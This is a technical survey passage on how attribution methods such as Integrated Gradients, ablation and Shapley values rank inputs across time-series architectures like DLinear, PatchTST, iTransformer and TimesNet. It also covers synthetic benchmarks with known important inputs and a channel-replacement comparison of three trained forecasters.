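For any linear model, Integrated Gradients, ablation and Shapley values with the forecast as payoff all give input *t* the score *q<sub>t</sub>* = *w<sub>t</sub>*(*x<sub>t</sub>* − *b<sub>t</sub>*), where *w<sub>t</sub>* is the input's weight and *b<sub>t</sub>* its baseline. Unlike the gradient, this score varies between windows. An input with a weight of 0.5 that is 1 unit above baseline scores 0.5, so it ranks below an input with a weight of 0.2 that is 4 units above baseline and scores 0.8.

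A closed form also exists when the payoff is the negative squared error. Zhao and colleagues expand that error into terms that involve one input or a pair of inputs. The Shapley value gives each input its own terms and half of every term it shares, which simplifies to

$$\phi_t = (e_0 + e_1)\,q_t ,$$

where *e*<sub>0</sub> is the forecast error with all inputs at baseline and *e*<sub>1</sub> is the error with all inputs present. The factor in front is the same for every input. For one window and one forecast step, the ranking by absolute size is therefore the same for both payoffs. Averages over many windows can differ, because the error-based score gives more weight to windows with large errors.

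Several other forecasters are equivalent to the same linear model. FITS, for example, applies a linear layer to the frequencies of a series instead of its values, but Toner and Darlow show that it can represent exactly the same functions as DLinear unless the horizon is more than two steps longer than the window. They also trained four linear designs with input normalisation on ETTh1 for 50 epochs, and their weight matrices were nearly identical. A linear model has a single solution that minimises squared error as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others, and all four designs approached it. Large weights should therefore keep their ranks across these designs, but weights of similar size may swap ranks, especially if training stops early, because the designs approached the solution at different speeds.

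### Channels that score exactly zero

The original DLinear, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, forecasts channel *i* from that channel's own history and uses the same weights for every channel. PatchTST, from Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, is channel-independent too. In both models,

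$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}_i}{\partial x_j} = 0 \quad \text{for every other channel } j .$$

If a model's output does not depend on channel *j*, gradients and Integrated Gradients are zero for that channel. Ablating or shuffling the channel does not change the output. Restoring it in a Shapley calculation also has no effect, provided that the values filled in for absent inputs don't depend on channel *j*.

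On Electricity, a channel-independent model therefore gives 320 of the 321 channels a score of exactly zero for any one target. Spearman's rho is undefined for a ranking of those 320 channels because the tied ranks have no variance. Sorting software will still print an order, often the order of the columns in the file, so the overlap between two such models' "top five" other channels depends only on how the software breaks ties. The overlap is 100 percent if the software keeps the column order, and the expected overlap is 5/320, or 1.6 percent, if it breaks ties at random.

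A channel can contain useful information even when PatchTST's attribution to it is zero. *iTransformer* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares its network with PatchTST, using 96 past steps and averaging the errors over four horizons. On the four ETT datasets, which record electricity transformers, the mean squared error was 0.383 for iTransformer and 0.381 for PatchTST. On Electricity, it was 0.178 for iTransformer and 0.205 for PatchTST. Even where the two are about equally accurate, their rankings of other channels can't be meaningfully compared, because PatchTST's attributions to those channels are all zero. The other channels also helped train PatchTST's shared weights, but attributions are computed with those weights fixed, so they don't measure that influence.

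Two models with the same architecture name can differ in whether these zeros apply. When Zhao and colleagues' DLinear forecasts temperature, air density ranks first in its attributions, so their version must combine channels, unlike the original DLinear.

### Patches, whole channels and periods

A Transformer applies attention to units called tokens. In text, these are usually words or parts of words, but a series of numbers has no standard equivalent, according to *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026). Early designs made each time step a token. PatchTST uses patches of consecutive time steps and iTransformer uses whole channels, so their attention weights can rank only those larger units. Gradients and ablation can still score single time steps.

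PatchTST's standard patches are 16 steps long and start every 8 steps. For a window of 336 steps, the model adds eight copies of the last value to the end and cuts the result into 42 patches. Most steps belong to two patches, but the eight oldest belong to only one. The most recent value enters the network in ten places, once in the second-to-last patch and nine times in the last. Its gradient is the sum over all ten, which may raise its rank, although the learned weights can offset this.

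Scoring whole patches can remove disagreements that appear when scoring single steps. The two earlier forecasters that averaged 96 lags shared no lags in their top-48 lists, but both give every block of 24 steps a total weight of 0.25. Since neighbouring values are similar, their signed scores for each block will be close.

*PatchDecomp* (Tomioka and Yoshimura, 2026) presents a forecaster whose output is an exact sum of patch contributions. Its patches for electricity prices are 24 hours long, so the contributions rank days and cannot identify the hour that mattered. A patch's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it, because attention weights add up to 1 and the remaining patches take over the removed patch's weight. Suppose two patches have values of 4 and 2 and weights of 0.5 each. They contribute 2 and 1, for an output of 3. Excluding the first patch from attention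 gives the second all the weight and lowers the output to 2, while excluding the second raises the output to 4. Both removals change the output by 1, so they rank the patches equally even though the first contributes twice as much.

iTransformer produces its token for each channel with a linear layer that has separate weights for every time step, so the order of the steps is not lost. What the token lacks is the channel's mean and standard deviation, as *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) points out, because the model normalises each channel first. A day that warms from 5 to 15 degrees therefore gives the same token as a day that warms from 20 to 30 along the same curve. If electricity demand depends on how hot it is, a network that receives unnormalised temperatures can use that information directly, but iTransformer cannot.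 The two may then rank temperature differently for a reason that no amount of training would remove.

TimesNet folds the series into a grid for each of its strongest periods. *TimesNet* (2022) describes this as separating variation within periods from variation between them. For 96 hourly steps and a period of 24, the grid has four rows of 24 hours. A 3 × 3 filter centred on 3 p.m. combines 2, 3 and 4 p.m. on that day with the same hours on the days before and after. Readings 24 hours apart are closer in the grid than readings five hours apart, so high attribution scores may appear in bands one day apart.

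TimesNet's choice of periods also depends on the input. If ablation weakens the daily cycle enough, the model may select a period of 19 instead of 24 and process the entire window on a different grid. A gradient does not reflect this switch, because it is computed on the grid already in use. Ablation and gradient attributions can therefore differ on TimesNet for a reason that doesn't apply to DLinear. *Long Input Sequence Network for Long Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which reuses the period-selection step, calls it unstable and recommends setting the periods in advance.

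### Receptive fields and recurrent memory

A temporal convolutional network can assign exact zeros to old time steps. Its receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect one output. If each layer has one filter of width *k*, the gaps between filter inputs double from layer to layer, and the forecast uses only the final position, then *n* layers cover

$$R = 1 + (k-1)(2^n - 1)$$

steps. With *k* = 3 and four layers, *R* is 31. In a window of 96 steps, the oldest 65 would all tie at zero, so a comparison with DLinear could say something about only 31 lags. Six layers would cover 127 steps and remove the zeros.

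Recurrent networks have no such cut-off, but the influence of old inputs usually fades. The network updates a hidden state *h<sub>t</sub>* at every step, and the effect of an early state on the last one is a product of matrices:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_k} = \prod_{t=k+1}^{T} J_t , \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} .$$

In a simple recurrent network, this product shrinks or grows exponentially with the distance between the two states, as *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, about 8 percent remains after 24 steps and 0.005 percent after 95. With a factor of 0.99, 38 percent remains after 95 steps. DLinear has no such product. It gives every lag its own weight, so yesterday's reading can easily outrank the reading from an hour ago.

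The same fading during training can prevent a network from learning relationships between distant events, according to *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012). An LSTM reduces the problem with its forget gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the stored memory at each step. Along the direct path through the stored memory, the gradient is the product of the gate values. The gates depend on the input, so the same LSTM can have a long memory in one window and a short one in another.

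An old input may have a small gradient because the network has forgotten it, in which case ablation will also give it a low score. The gradient may also be small because the input pushed a hidden unit close to its limit, where small changes have little effect. When a tanh unit's output is 0.9999, the gradient through it is multiplied by about 0.0002. If an early spike put the unit there and the network has kept it there since, removing the spike could change the forecast considerably even though the spike's gradient is almost zero. So a gradient ranking that favors recent inputs does not establish that an LSTM ignores older data. The poor benchmark results of attribution methods on LSTMs are another reason for caution.

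### Input normalisation

Many forecasters normalise the window by subtracting a reference level, then add the level back to the forecast. This helps when the level of a series drifts, but it also changes the gradients. For example, a linear layer over a four-step window might have inner weights (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), where step 4 is the most recent. Without normalisation, these weights are the gradients.

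Zeng and colleagues' NLinear uses the last value as the reference level. The forecast becomes

$$\hat{y} = x_4 + 0.3(x_1 - x_4) + 0.1(x_2 - x_4) + 0.1(x_3 - x_4) .$$

The inner weight of step 4 has no effect, because the step's normalised value is always zero. The step's gradient is instead 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the reference level is the window mean, each step's gradient is its inner weight plus an equal share of the difference between 1 and the sum of the inner weights, here (1 − 0.6)/4 = 0.1.

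| Reference level | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Step 1 |
| Last value | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Step 4 |
| Window mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Step 1 |

Toner and Darlow prove that both kinds of normalisation make the gradients sum to 1, so raising the whole window by one unit raises the forecast by one unit.

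The example keeps the inner weights fixed, whereas training would adjust them to suit the normalisation. NLinear was among the four designs whose overall weights were nearly identical after training on ETTh1, so the two reference levels need not lead to different rankings. Attributions can also differ depending on whether an analyst scores the normalised values or the original readings. In NLinear, scores for the normalised values reflect the inner weights, while scores for the original readings include the 0.5 for step 4. A comparison between architectures should use the original readings for both models.

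Most models that subtract the mean also divide by the window's standard deviation and multiply by it again at the end. In a linear model the two operations cancel, except that the bias is multiplied by the standard deviation, so the gradients depend on the window's values. With a bias of 0.5 and the values (1, 2, 3, 6), the gradients in the last row of the table become about (0.27, 0.13, 0.20, 0.40), and step 4 moves to first place. With the values (6, 3, 2, 1), step 1 stays first at about 0.60.

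In networks that combine channels, this normalisation can make Integrated Gradients miss the influence of channels other than the target. Suppose each channel's baseline is a flat line at its training average. Moving the whole window towards this baseline along a straight path changes each channel's mean and standard deviation but not its shape. Normalisation removes these changes, so the inner network receives the same input all along the path. The forecast changes only because the model adds back the target channel's mean and standard deviation at the end. Every other channel's scores therefore sum to almost zero over its lags, even if the network relies heavily on that channel, though individual cells can still have large positive and negative scores. Ablating the whole channel would reveal the dependence, because replacing it with a flat line changes its shape.

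### Masked inputs outside the training data

Ablation, permutation and Shapley methods all evaluate the model on altered inputs that may not resemble anything in the training data. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* and call a raw value of zero implausible. Two models can make the same predictions on all real data and still respond differently to such a value.

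Suppose two channels always have the same value. Model A forecasts *x*<sub>1</sub>, and model B forecasts *x*<sub>1</sub> + (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)². On real data the squared term is zero, so both models make identical forecasts. Their gradients are also identical, 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2. Now let both channels equal 2 and ablate them one at a time with a baseline of zero:

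| Model | Forecast | Channel 1 masked | Channel 2 masked | Ablation scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 and −4 |

By absolute size, channel 1 ranks first for A and channel 2 ranks first for B. The scores correctly describe what each model does with the masked input, but they disagree about an input that never occurs in practice. Integrated Gradients gives 2 and 0 for both models because its path keeps the two channels equal.

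Architectures differ in how they respond to unusual values. DLinear's forecast changes in proportion to the input, however extreme it is. An LSTM's hidden state is bounded, which limits the effect of an extreme value. Normalisation can spread the effect of one masked step over the whole window. If a window of 96 steps has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and ablation sets one typical step to a training average of 0, the standard deviation rises to about 0.36. In normalised units, the other 95 steps end up about 45 percent closer together, and the masked step appears as a drop of about eight standard deviations. An ablation score for that step therefore includes the network's response to 95 distorted values and one outlier.

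Models can also differ in how much masked input they were trained on. Nie and colleagues pretrain one version of PatchTST to reconstruct patches they have set to zero, whereas ordinary DLinear training includes no zeroed patches. If the two models' rankings differ under zero masking, some of the difference may come from this difference in training.

More realistic replacements reduce the problem but change what the scores mean. Zheng and colleagues replace a removed patch with the channel's usual seasonal pattern, adjusted to the current window's level and scale. Because the replacement keeps the window's level and scale, no patch can receive credit for them.

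Another option is to predict the missing values from the remaining inputs, but this can give credit to inputs that the model never uses. Suppose a model forecasts *x*<sub>1</sub> and ignores *x*<sub>2</sub>, both inputs have mean 0 and equal variance, and their correlation is 0.9. When *x*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1, predicting *x*<sub>1</sub> from *x*<sub>2</sub> alone gives 0.9, and the Shapley values are 0.55 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0.45 for *x*<sub>2</sub>. With this replacement, even when a channel-independent model forecasts one channel, other channels can get scores above zero, because the scores reflect correlations in the data as well as the model's computation.

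## Tests on synthetic series where the important inputs are known

An architecture's equations limit which inputs a network can use, but they don't determine which of those inputs it relies on after training. Researchers can study this with synthetic series. They start from an uninformative background, add a predictive pattern in chosen channels and time steps, and record its location as a mask. They then train several architectures on the data, apply one attribution method to all of them, and compare the attributions with the mask.

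*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) offers software for this design and lists common ways to score the match. Three of them can give very different results for the same attribution. Suppose the pattern covers three of ten time steps, and a method assigns those steps scores of 5, 1 and 0, two other steps 2 each, and the rest 0. The "pointing game" checks only whether the highest score lies inside the pattern, so this attribution passes. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score inside the pattern, here 60 percent. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the three highest-scoring steps that lie inside the pattern, here one in three.

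These scores measure correctness, not agreement between architectures. Two networks that both have a rank accuracy of 1 must share the same top inputs, but if both score 0.5, their top lists may each contain a different half of the pattern and have no inputs in common.

The design also assumes that an accurate network relies on the planted pattern. This is probably true if the pattern is the only information about the class, but Baer warns that the generating process can accidentally create other differences between the classes, which the network can use as a shortcut. A low score can therefore mean either that the attribution method failed or that the network solved the task in another way.

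### The benchmark of 2020

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. In four of the benchmark's ten designs, the informative cells form a box, and the researchers add 1 to every cell in the box for one class and subtract 1 for the other. The box either stays in the middle or moves from series to series. The box covers more than 35 percent of the cells in the normal version and less than 10 percent in the small one. The other six designs confine the signal to a few time steps or a few channels, or make the class depend on where the signal is instead of its value. Each design is combined with seven kinds of background, from white noise to autoregressive and periodic series, for a total of 70 datasets.

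The researchers trained an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention (which lets the network look at several time steps at once), a TCN and a Transformer. They reported results only for networks with more than 95 percent accuracy and compared ten attribution methods with random rankings. Because they knew how the background was generated, they could mask an input by replacing it with a fresh draw from that background instead of an unrealistic constant.

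Their two main measures were weighted precision and weighted recall. Weighted precision is the share of the attribution in the highest-ranked cells that falls on informative cells. Weighted recall is the share of the attribution on informative cells that falls in the highest-ranked cells. Weighting makes recall lenient, because an informative cell with a score of zero doesn't count toward it. If a method gives two informative cells a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0, its weighted recall is 100 percent even though it missed half of them.

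Architecture affected precision and recall most, while the attribution methods hardly differed. This is further evidence that a method's correctness varies with the network. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021), which used the same four architectures and benchmark, reported the worst results for Transformers.

However, the networks may also have used different cells. In the white-noise version with a fixed box, each informative cell has a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up *n* of them is correct with probability Φ(√*n*), which is 95.8 percent for three cells. The normal box contains at least 875. Two networks could therefore pass the accuracy threshold using entirely different cells, and correct attributions would then miss most of the box. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not need all the informative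 inputs, and they included smaller boxes to reduce the redundancy, but even a box of 100 cells contains many more than a classifier needs.

The methods usually found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly all channels at those steps, including channels with no information. Redundancy cannot easily explain this result. When the researchers presented the same data as an image to an ordinary convolutional network, gradients separated the informative channels from the others. They also got clear results from a TCN when they rearranged a multivariate series into one long channel. They concluded that attribution fails when time and channels are separate dimensions of the input, but they left the mathematical reason open. On this evidence, a ranking of time steps is more trustworthy than a ranking of cells.

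Their proposed remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and channels separately:

1. Set all channels at one time step to zero, recompute the attributions, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. This sum is the step's time score.
2. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the channel scores.
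3. Multiply the time score by the channel score to get the final attribution of each cell.

On the TCN, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 with a fixed box and from 0.225 to 0.335 with a moving one. It also improved the maps on the other architectures, though not for smoothed gradients. If a tenth of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, rescaling needs about 300 attribution runs per series instead of one. A faster variant needs 100, but it computes a single score per channel for the whole series, so it ranks the channels in the same order at every time step. Its rankings would therefore look stable over time even if the network's use of channels changed. A later method, WinTSR, adapts rescaling to windows of time steps.

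### Classes that differ in frequency

A mask over time steps cannot describe every kind of information. For example, when two classes differ in how fast a signal oscillates, no single time step contains the difference. *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* cites brain recordings as data in which frequency often matters.

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, ran ten experiments on artificial series made of sine waves. In four, the class depended on a shapelet, a short distinctive shape that covered a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave. They trained six classifiers, including an LSTM, a convolutional network and a TCN, and applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activation with a reference), Kernel SHAP and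 LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction). The methods failed to give interpretable results when the class depended on the wave's properties instead of a time region.

The classifiers were not equally accurate, which limits comparisons between them. When the classes differed in phase, the convolutional network reached 96 percent accuracy and the TCN 98 percent, but the plain LSTM reached only 52 percent, about the same as guessing. An attribution for that LSTM describes a network that has not learned the task. When the classes differed in shapelets, the LSTM reached 85 percent and the convolutional network only 62 percent. *What about the Latent Space?* recommends trying several methods and, if the maps remain unclear, comparing each series with a similar one from the other class. It also suggests computing frequencies first and using them as the model's inputs if the analyst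 knows that frequency matters.

Two architectures can rank time steps differently even when both rely on the same frequency. If a wave repeats ten times in the window, any two or three cycles are enough to determine its frequency. A convolutional network might use the first cycles and an LSTM the last, so their rankings of time steps would be nearly opposite. A ranking of frequencies would put the same frequency first for both.

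*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) extends Integrated Gradients to rank features in any domain that an invertible, differentiable transformation of the series can reach, such as frequency. *CENDRe* (2026) can test these rankings because it includes 400-step series with masks that mark which time steps and which of 201 frequencies are important. It also gives the absence of a pattern its own mask, since a network may recognise a class by what is missing.

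### Forecasters with planted lags

The benchmarks described so far used classifiers. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (Delibasoglu and Heintz, 2025) uses eight synthetic forecasting datasets, SYN1 to SYN8. Each target is built from the current and past values of selected features, plus noise, so the important inputs are known. The important lags are 1 to 15 in SYN1 and 71 to 77 in SYN5. Two of the three features matter in each dataset except SYN8, which mixes SYN5 and SYN6 and uses all three.

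The CrossScaleNet paper compared its model, which combines several time scales with attention across patches, with iTransformer, TimeMixer, PatchTST and other forecasters. Features were ranked using ablation and Integrated Gradients. With ablation, CrossScaleNet identified the important features best on SYN5 to SYN8, the datasets with distant lags, while TimeMixer did poorly. With Integrated Gradients, iTransformer did better. Because the best-performing model depended on the attribution method, it is hard to conclude that any architecture is easier to explain. The feature scores appear only as bars in a chart, so readers can't compute a rank correlation between the forecasters.

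TimeMixer may have failed to learn the distant lags, or it may have learned them in a form that ablation did not detect. The datasets were hard. The best version of CrossScaleNet had a mean squared error of 0.017 on SYN1 and 0.010 on SYN2, but between 0.24 and 0.26 on SYN5, SYN6 and SYN7. If a forecaster has not learned to use a feature, a faithful method should give that feature a low score. The comparison would be more informative if it included only forecasters with similarly low errors, as the 2020 benchmark did with its accuracy threshold.

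Delibasoglu and Heintz also compared how well attention weights locate the important lags, and their own model again came first. They report that iTransformer's attention did not capture the lags, but its weights rank channels rather than time steps. PatchTST's attention roughly followed the important lags, even though the model is channel-independent.

### A load curve with known Shapley values

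A mask only separates important inputs from unimportant ones. Hertel and colleagues wanted a standard that also specifies how important each input is, so they calculated Shapley values for the process that generated their data. They made 120,000 artificial electricity-load series, each two weeks long, with daily and weekly cycles, a weak yearly cycle, random holidays and a multiplier that raises or lowers the load. They added two inputs of pure noise. The models received the first week's load and the other inputs for both weeks, and predicted the second week's load.

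To compute the true values, they treated the generating process as the model. They left out inputs in turn, generated 1,000 alternatives consistent with the remaining inputs, and averaged the resulting loads.

Three networks forecast the series almost equally well. The root mean squared error was 0.059 for a standard Transformer, 0.059 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT, which combines an LSTM with attention) and 0.060 for the team's own SHAPformer. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so none of them could have done much better. Their importance scores nevertheless differed:

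| Network and method | Match with the true importances | Scores for the two noise inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer, its own SHAP algorithm | Close, except that the month scores too low | About zero |
| Transformer, Permutation Explainer | Off for past load, hour and weekday | About zero |
| Transformer, Custom Masker | Off for past load, hour and weekday | Above zero |
| TFT, built-in weights | Neither of its two sets of weights matches | Above zero |

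The Permutation Explainer and the Custom Masker are two SHAP algorithms applied here to the same trained Transformer, so their different scores for the noise inputs must come from the algorithms. SHAPformer has the same architecture as the standard Transformer but was trained with each day's load and each other input hidden half of the time. So the table contains no clean comparison between architectures, even though it lists three networks.

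SHAPformer matches the true values closely partly because of how the team defined them. The hour and the weekday can be inferred from last week's load, so the true values include that information in the load's importance. SHAPformer was trained to make the best forecast from whatever inputs remain, so it assigns importance in the same way. The Permutation Explainer instead fills in missing inputs as if the inputs were unrelated. If the standard Transformer takes the time of day from the clock input and ignores the same information in the load, a low score for the load describes the network correctly but differs from the "true" value.

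Hertel and colleagues acknowledge this distinction between explanations that are true to the data and those that are true to the model, and they consider it reasonable for a forecaster to rely on either the calendar or the past load. As future work, they propose training other architectures with randomly hidden inputs. This would allow a fairer comparison, but it would also change the networks and might make their rankings more alike than those of ordinarily trained models.

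### When two checks of the same attribution disagree

Real data have no mask marking the important inputs, so researchers usually test attributions by perturbation, removing the highest-ranked inputs and measuring how much the prediction changes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this test agrees with the known locations of the important inputs. The study used eight datasets of single-channel series with 150 steps, each series containing a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend at a random position in white noise. In class 1, the pattern was either twice as strong as in class 0 or twice as long (60 steps instead of 30).

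They trained two convolutional classifiers. ResNet stacks layers with connections that skip some of them, and InceptionTime runs filters of several lengths side by side. The attribution methods were gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, a form of ablation. Each attribution received two grades:

- The ground-truth score is the area under the precision–recall curve, rescaled so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The rescaling matters because a longer pattern is easier to hit by chance.
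- The degradation score compares two ways of removing time steps, one starting with the highest-ranked and the other with the lowest-ranked. It is the average difference in the network's confidence, and it is positive if removing the highest-ranked steps does more damage.

The two grades often favoured opposite classes. The ground-truth score was higher for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, whereas the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. Within a dataset and class, their rank correlation ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29. The size of the conflict also depended on the network, as the results for Integrated Gradients on sine waves of different strength show. Here the degradation test replaced the removed steps with zeros:

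| Network | Class | Ground-truth score | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0 (weak wave) | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| ResNet | 1 (strong wave) | 0.26 | −0.07 |
| InceptionTime | 0 (weak wave) | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| InceptionTime | 1 (strong wave) | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Both networks classified at least 99.7 percent of the test series correctly. When checked against the inputs known to be important, the method did slightly better for ResNet on strong waves than on weak ones. Judged by degradation alone, it would seem to work very well on weak waves and not at all on strong ones.

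A likely reason is that a network can associate the replacement value with one of the classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, after finding similar differences between classes on four real datasets. If ResNet tends to assign a partly erased series to class 1, erasing the important steps of a class 1 series won't reduce the network's confidence, however accurate the attribution is. Architectures can differ in this tendency, so their degradation scores can differ even when their attributions are equally good.

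The ground-truth scores differ between the networks as well. Averaged over the eight datasets and both classes, they are higher for InceptionTime with every method:

| Method | ResNet | InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Better classification does not explain the gap. On pulses of different strength, InceptionTime was less accurate than ResNet (72 percent versus 90 percent), but its gradient score for the stronger pulse was higher (0.75 versus 0.31).

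### A failed method or a different solution

A low score can be hard to interpret, as the level shifts of different length show. Both networks classified every test series correctly. For the longer shift, gradients scored 0.48 on ResNet but almost exactly 0, the level of a random ranking, on InceptionTime. Baer and colleagues suggest that attributions for level shifts concentrate on the points where the level changes. A network can determine the length of a shift from its two ends, in which case a correct attribution would give little weight to most points in the mask.

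The data may also contain a shortcut. The researchers standardised the series before training, and their description suggests they did so for each series separately. If so, a longer shift would raise the mean more and push the rest of the series further below zero. With a shift of 2 and noise of variance 1, the background would average about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1. Time steps outside the mask would then carry information about the class, and a low ground-truth score would be appropriate for a network that used them.

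Only a test of the network itself, made without using any attribution, can separate these explanations. One can replace the planted window with fresh background noise and see whether accuracy falls to chance. If it does, the network depends on the pattern, and a method that finds nothing there has probably failed. Replacing individual parts of the window, such as the ends of a level shift, would show which parts the network uses. For standardised series, the test has to be run twice, with the replacement made before standardisation and then after it, because only replacement before standardisation also removes the shortcut in the background.

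*TimeSliver* (2026), which introduces its own classifier, compares attribution methods by training new networks on only the highest-ranked time points. It uses four architectures and reports their average accuracy. Retraining shows whether the selected points contain enough information for a new network, but not whether the original network used them. The average also hides any differences between the four architectures.

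Researchers can also deliberately add a second pattern that a network could use to classify the series. *CENDRe* includes six dataset variants with different proportions of a confounder, an additional pattern that could mislead a classifier. If two networks were trained on such data, replacing each pattern in turn would show which one each network relies on. An attribution method could then be judged against the pattern each network uses, instead of against a single mask for both.

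## Replacing one channel at a time in three trained forecasters

Choi and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether different architectures rely on the same channels. They replaced one input channel at a time in trained iTransformer, TimesNet and TimeMixer networks and measured how much worse the forecasts became. The test used real data, which has no mask marking the important inputs.

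### Related, useful and used

An "important" channel can be one that correlates with the target, one that improves a prediction of the target, or one that a trained network depends on. Choi and colleagues define a separate score for each meaning. Channel *j* is related to target *i* if its present value correlates with the target's value *h* steps later:

$$A_{ij}(h) = \left|\mathrm{Corr}\big(x_j(t),\, x_i(t+h)\big)\right| .$$

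It is useful if adding it to a simple predictor lowers the error *L<sub>i</sub>* on the target:

$$P_{ij} = 100\left(1 - \frac{L_i(f_{i\leftarrow j})}{L_i(f_i)}\right) .$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* uses only the target's own history, and *f<sub>i←j</sub>* also uses channel *j*. If the error falls from 0.20 to 0.19, *P* is 5 percent. The predictor is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. It reduces each history to four numbers: the last value, the means of the last 3 and last 12 steps, and the change over 12 steps. The researchers first subtract the part of channel *j*'s numbers that the target's own numbers can predict. One customer may therefore be of little use in forecasting another with the same daily routine, even though the two are strongly related.

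Finally, a trained network *F* uses channel *j* if its error rises when that channel's history comes from another window:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi} 100\,\frac{L_i\big(F(\tilde X_{j,\pi})\big) - L_i\big(F(X)\big)}{L_i\big(F(X)\big)} .$$

This is the network's functional reliance on the channel. Π is the set of 16 donor assignments π, and the tilde marks the input after the replacement.

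A network can learn to depend on other channels without forecasting more accurately than a network that cannot use them. On ETTh1, with forecasts of 720 hours, iTransformer had a mean squared error of 0.4859, and PatchTST, which forecasts each channel only from its own history, had 0.4860. Yet iTransformer's error rose by 3.6 percent when the researchers replaced the histories of all the other channels.

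Usefulness to the ridge predictor is also a poor guide to which channels a network uses. The median rank correlation between usefulness and reliance was −0.354 for iTransformer, 0.029 for TimesNet and 0.053 for TimeMixer. One plausible reason is that the networks read all 96 past steps of the target, while the ridge predictor uses only a four-number summary of them. A channel may help the ridge predictor only by supplying information that the summary has lost.

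Choi and colleagues then tried to make iTransformer use the channels that the ridge predictor found useful. They selected at most ten channels per target for each forecast length and compared this with using a single set for all lengths. Choosing by length lowered the ridge predictor's error in 21 of 32 combinations of dataset and length, by 5.2 percent on average. A small nonlinear network given the same channels improved in much the same cases, and its gains had a correlation of 0.713 with the ridge gains over 20 combinations. When they restricted iTransformer's last attention layer to those channels and fine-tuned it, the average gain was only 0.2 percent, and the correlation with the ridge gains was 0.057. However, the two earlier attention layers still mixed all the channels, so information from the excluded ones could have reached the last layer.

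### The same replacements in three networks

The comparison between architectures uses 192-step forecasts on Electricity and 720-step forecasts on Solar (137 channels) and ETTh1 (7 channels). The targets were six channels from Electricity, six from Solar and all seven from ETTh1. On ETTh1, the researchers scored all six other channels for each target. On the larger datasets, they scored about 30 candidates per target: the eight most correlated with it, up to twelve that were useful to the ridge predictor, and ten random ones. This gave 393 pairs of a target and another channel. The researchers used the same pairs, 512 test windows and 16 donor assignments for all three networks.

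| Networks | Median rank correlation | Mean rank correlation | Top-5 Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer and TimesNet | −0.091 | 0.045 | 0.348 |
| iTransformer and TimeMixer | −0.009 | −0.032 | 0.301 |
| TimesNet and TimeMixer | 0.103 | 0.100 | 0.357 |

The overlap of about a third between top-five lists is about what random rankings would produce. The expected Jaccard index for random rankings is 0.72 on ETTh1, where any two top-five lists share at least four channels, and 0.10 when there are about 30 candidates. Over the 19 targets, it averages about 0.33.

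The correlations are also compatible with chance. If the rankings were unrelated and the targets independent, the mean of 19 such correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and all three observed means lie within 1.5 standard deviations of zero. The sample is large enough to rule out strong agreement on average, but too small to rule out a weak correlation of around 0.1. Agreement on one of the datasets can't be ruled out either, because Choi and colleagues report these correlations only for all 19 targets together.

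They do report the split-half reliabilities by dataset. In each cell below, the first figure comes from splitting the donors and the second from splitting the test windows at random:

| Network | Electricity | Solar | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.609 / 0.487 | 0.771 / 0.830 | 0.943 / 0.943 |
| TimesNet | 0.927 / 0.943 | 0.983 / 0.988 | 0.943 / 1.000 |
| TimeMixer | 0.921 / 0.888 | 0.951 / 0.696 | 0.886 / 0.943 |

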